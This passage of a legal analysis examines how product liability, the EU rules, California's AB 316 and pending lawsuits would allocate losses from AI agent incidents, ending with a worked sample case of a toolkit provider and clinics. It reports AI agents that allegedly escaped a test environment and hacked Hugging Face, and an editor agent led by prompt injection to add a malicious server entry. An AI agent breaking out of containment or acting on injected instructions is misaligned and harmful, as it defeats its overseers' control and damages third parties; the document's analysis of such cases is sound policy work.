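Product liability and negligence law would not cover many of the losses. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant usually cannot use either to recover money lost without injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in 1986, in a dispute over faulty ship turbines, reasoning that contracts handle such losses better. Courts disagree about whether deleted files count as property. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, which patients may be unable to show if criminals have copied their records but not yet misused them.

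### Whether AI software is a product in American law

Traditional product liability covers physical goods, so defendants often argue that software is a service or a form of speech. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide on bail was not a product under the state's law.

A federal judge in Florida took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to go ahead where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because the complaint alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the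 app.

The preliminary decision addressed only whether the complaint could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other claimants have followed the same strategy. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's GPT-4o model was defectively designed and encouraged a man who was stalking his former girlfriend.

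Judge Conway's distinction would help patients who sued over a launch field, because starting a program is plainly something the toolkit does, and A could hardly call it speech. Her treatment of Google would help them less, because it depended on Google's alleged role in building the finished app.

The AI LEAD Act would settle part of the question nationally by treating AI systems as products and letting individuals, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs. Companies could not use contracts to waive this liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It appears not to have left committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it became law, A could argue that a program launcher is not an AI system.

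### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

California's AB 316, which has applied since January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

AB 316 could matter in a case like OX's Windsurf demonstration, in which the editor's agent added the malicious server entry itself. Windsurf's maker could not defend itself by blaming the agent, but it could still blame the attacker's web page and MCP's launch behaviour. AB 316 does not help the patients in the sample case, because A's toolkit made no decisions of its own.

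One of the first tests of AB 316 is a lawsuit over the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. The group alleges that OpenAI violated California's law on computer access and its ban on unfair business practices (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It wants a court order to stop such practices, and says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

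The complaint shows how a deliberate setting can become evidence. The group alleges that OpenAI disabled the agents' cybersecurity guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the claim as a failure to control hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were out of control. OpenAI could argue that researchers need to switch off guardrails to measure what a model can do. The court would then have to consider whether OpenAI's other precautions were adequate for such a test.

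State officials have made a similar argument. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment, knowing the models were dangerous (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

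These cases are only partly comparable with a risky default, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, whereas A published a tool that another company set up badly. The cases are at an early stage, but the plaintiffs use a company's deliberate choice as proof that it knew of the risk and accepted it, and patients could use A's reply in the same way.

Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies list every plausible risk in investor disclosures, so this is weak evidence of how courts will rule. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, also found no clear answer in existing law.

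### Whether providers should be liable without fault

Opponents of strict liability for providers argue that a provider would have to insure against losses at thousands of companies it knows nothing about. It might charge for toolkits that are now free, or stop publishing them, which would hurt small integrators most. Firms might also donate their code to foundations mainly to escape liability. And if the provider always paid, integrators, like the pedestrians in Shavell's analysis, would have less reason to take care in securing their own products.

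Supporters can reply that strict product liability does not make a manufacturer pay for every accident. The patients must still show that the toolkit was defective, and A is exempt if the defect came from B's design. B is also liable to the patients, so it still has a reason to be careful. The EU exempts volunteers and lets small software firms agree with integrators that the firms will not have to share the cost.

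The strongest objection is the argument about misuse, which is convincing when an integrator does something nobody could have predicted or when no safer design exists. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent fully resistant to hidden instructions, so making providers pay for every successful prompt injection would mostly turn them into insurers. The argument is weaker for a launch field, because researchers have described both the misuse and an inexpensive way to make it less likely.

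The EU is still debating whether to adopt further liability rules for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties in the European Parliament are divided over a new law. A Green member mocked the argument that liability harms innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

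### The result in the sample case

The sample case gives only a total loss of 400,000 euros. Suppose this is the sum of the four amounts in the table, and that 2,000 of the 10,000 patients claim compensation for the leak. Suppose also that the assistant and the toolkit both went on the market after 8 December 2026, in a country that has adopted the new rules. The last column shows the likely result if the same attack had hit American clinics.

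| Loss | Amount | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients restore deleted private photographs, at 200 euros each | 40,000 euros | B pays. A is also liable if its toolkit is commercial and defective | Uncertain, because a court may not treat the files as property |
| 2,000 patients claim for copied records, at 100 euros each | 200,000 euros | The clinics and B pay under the GDPR. A probably owes nothing | The clinics and B may have to pay patients who show concrete harm. A probably owes nothing |
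| The clinics notify patients and lose bookings | 100,000 euros | Product liability does not cover it. The clinics depend on their contract with B | The economic loss rule probably blocks a claim. The clinics depend on their contract with B |
| B investigates the attack and repairs its product | 60,000 euros | B bears it, apart from the little its contract with A might allow | Same result |

In the EU, the patients can probably recover the full 240,000 euros, but almost all of it from the clinics and B. Patients whose photographs were deleted could also claim under the GDPR, because destroying personal data through poor security is a breach too. That would let them claim from the clinics if B went bankrupt. Health records are more sensitive than telephone numbers, so a court might award more than 100 euros for the leak.

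A could owe the patients at most the 40,000 euros for the photographs, a tenth of the total. It could owe them nothing if a court accepts the open-source exemption or blames only B's design. In the United States, A might also face punitive damages, but only if a court first accepted one of the patients' claims against it.

Even this limited liability could change A's decision about the default. In the earlier cost comparison, each integrator had a 2% chance of an attack, and one protection in ten failed. If 1,000 integrators all protected themselves, two attacks would succeed. If each destroyed 40,000 euros' worth of private data and A had to pay for all of it, A would owe 80,000 euros, more than the 50,000 euros it would cost to change the toolkit. If half of the integrators never learned of the danger, eleven attacks would succeed and A would owe 440,000 euros.

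These sums assume that every attacker deletes private files. If an attacker only copied the records, A would owe nothing under the Directive, however many patients were affected.
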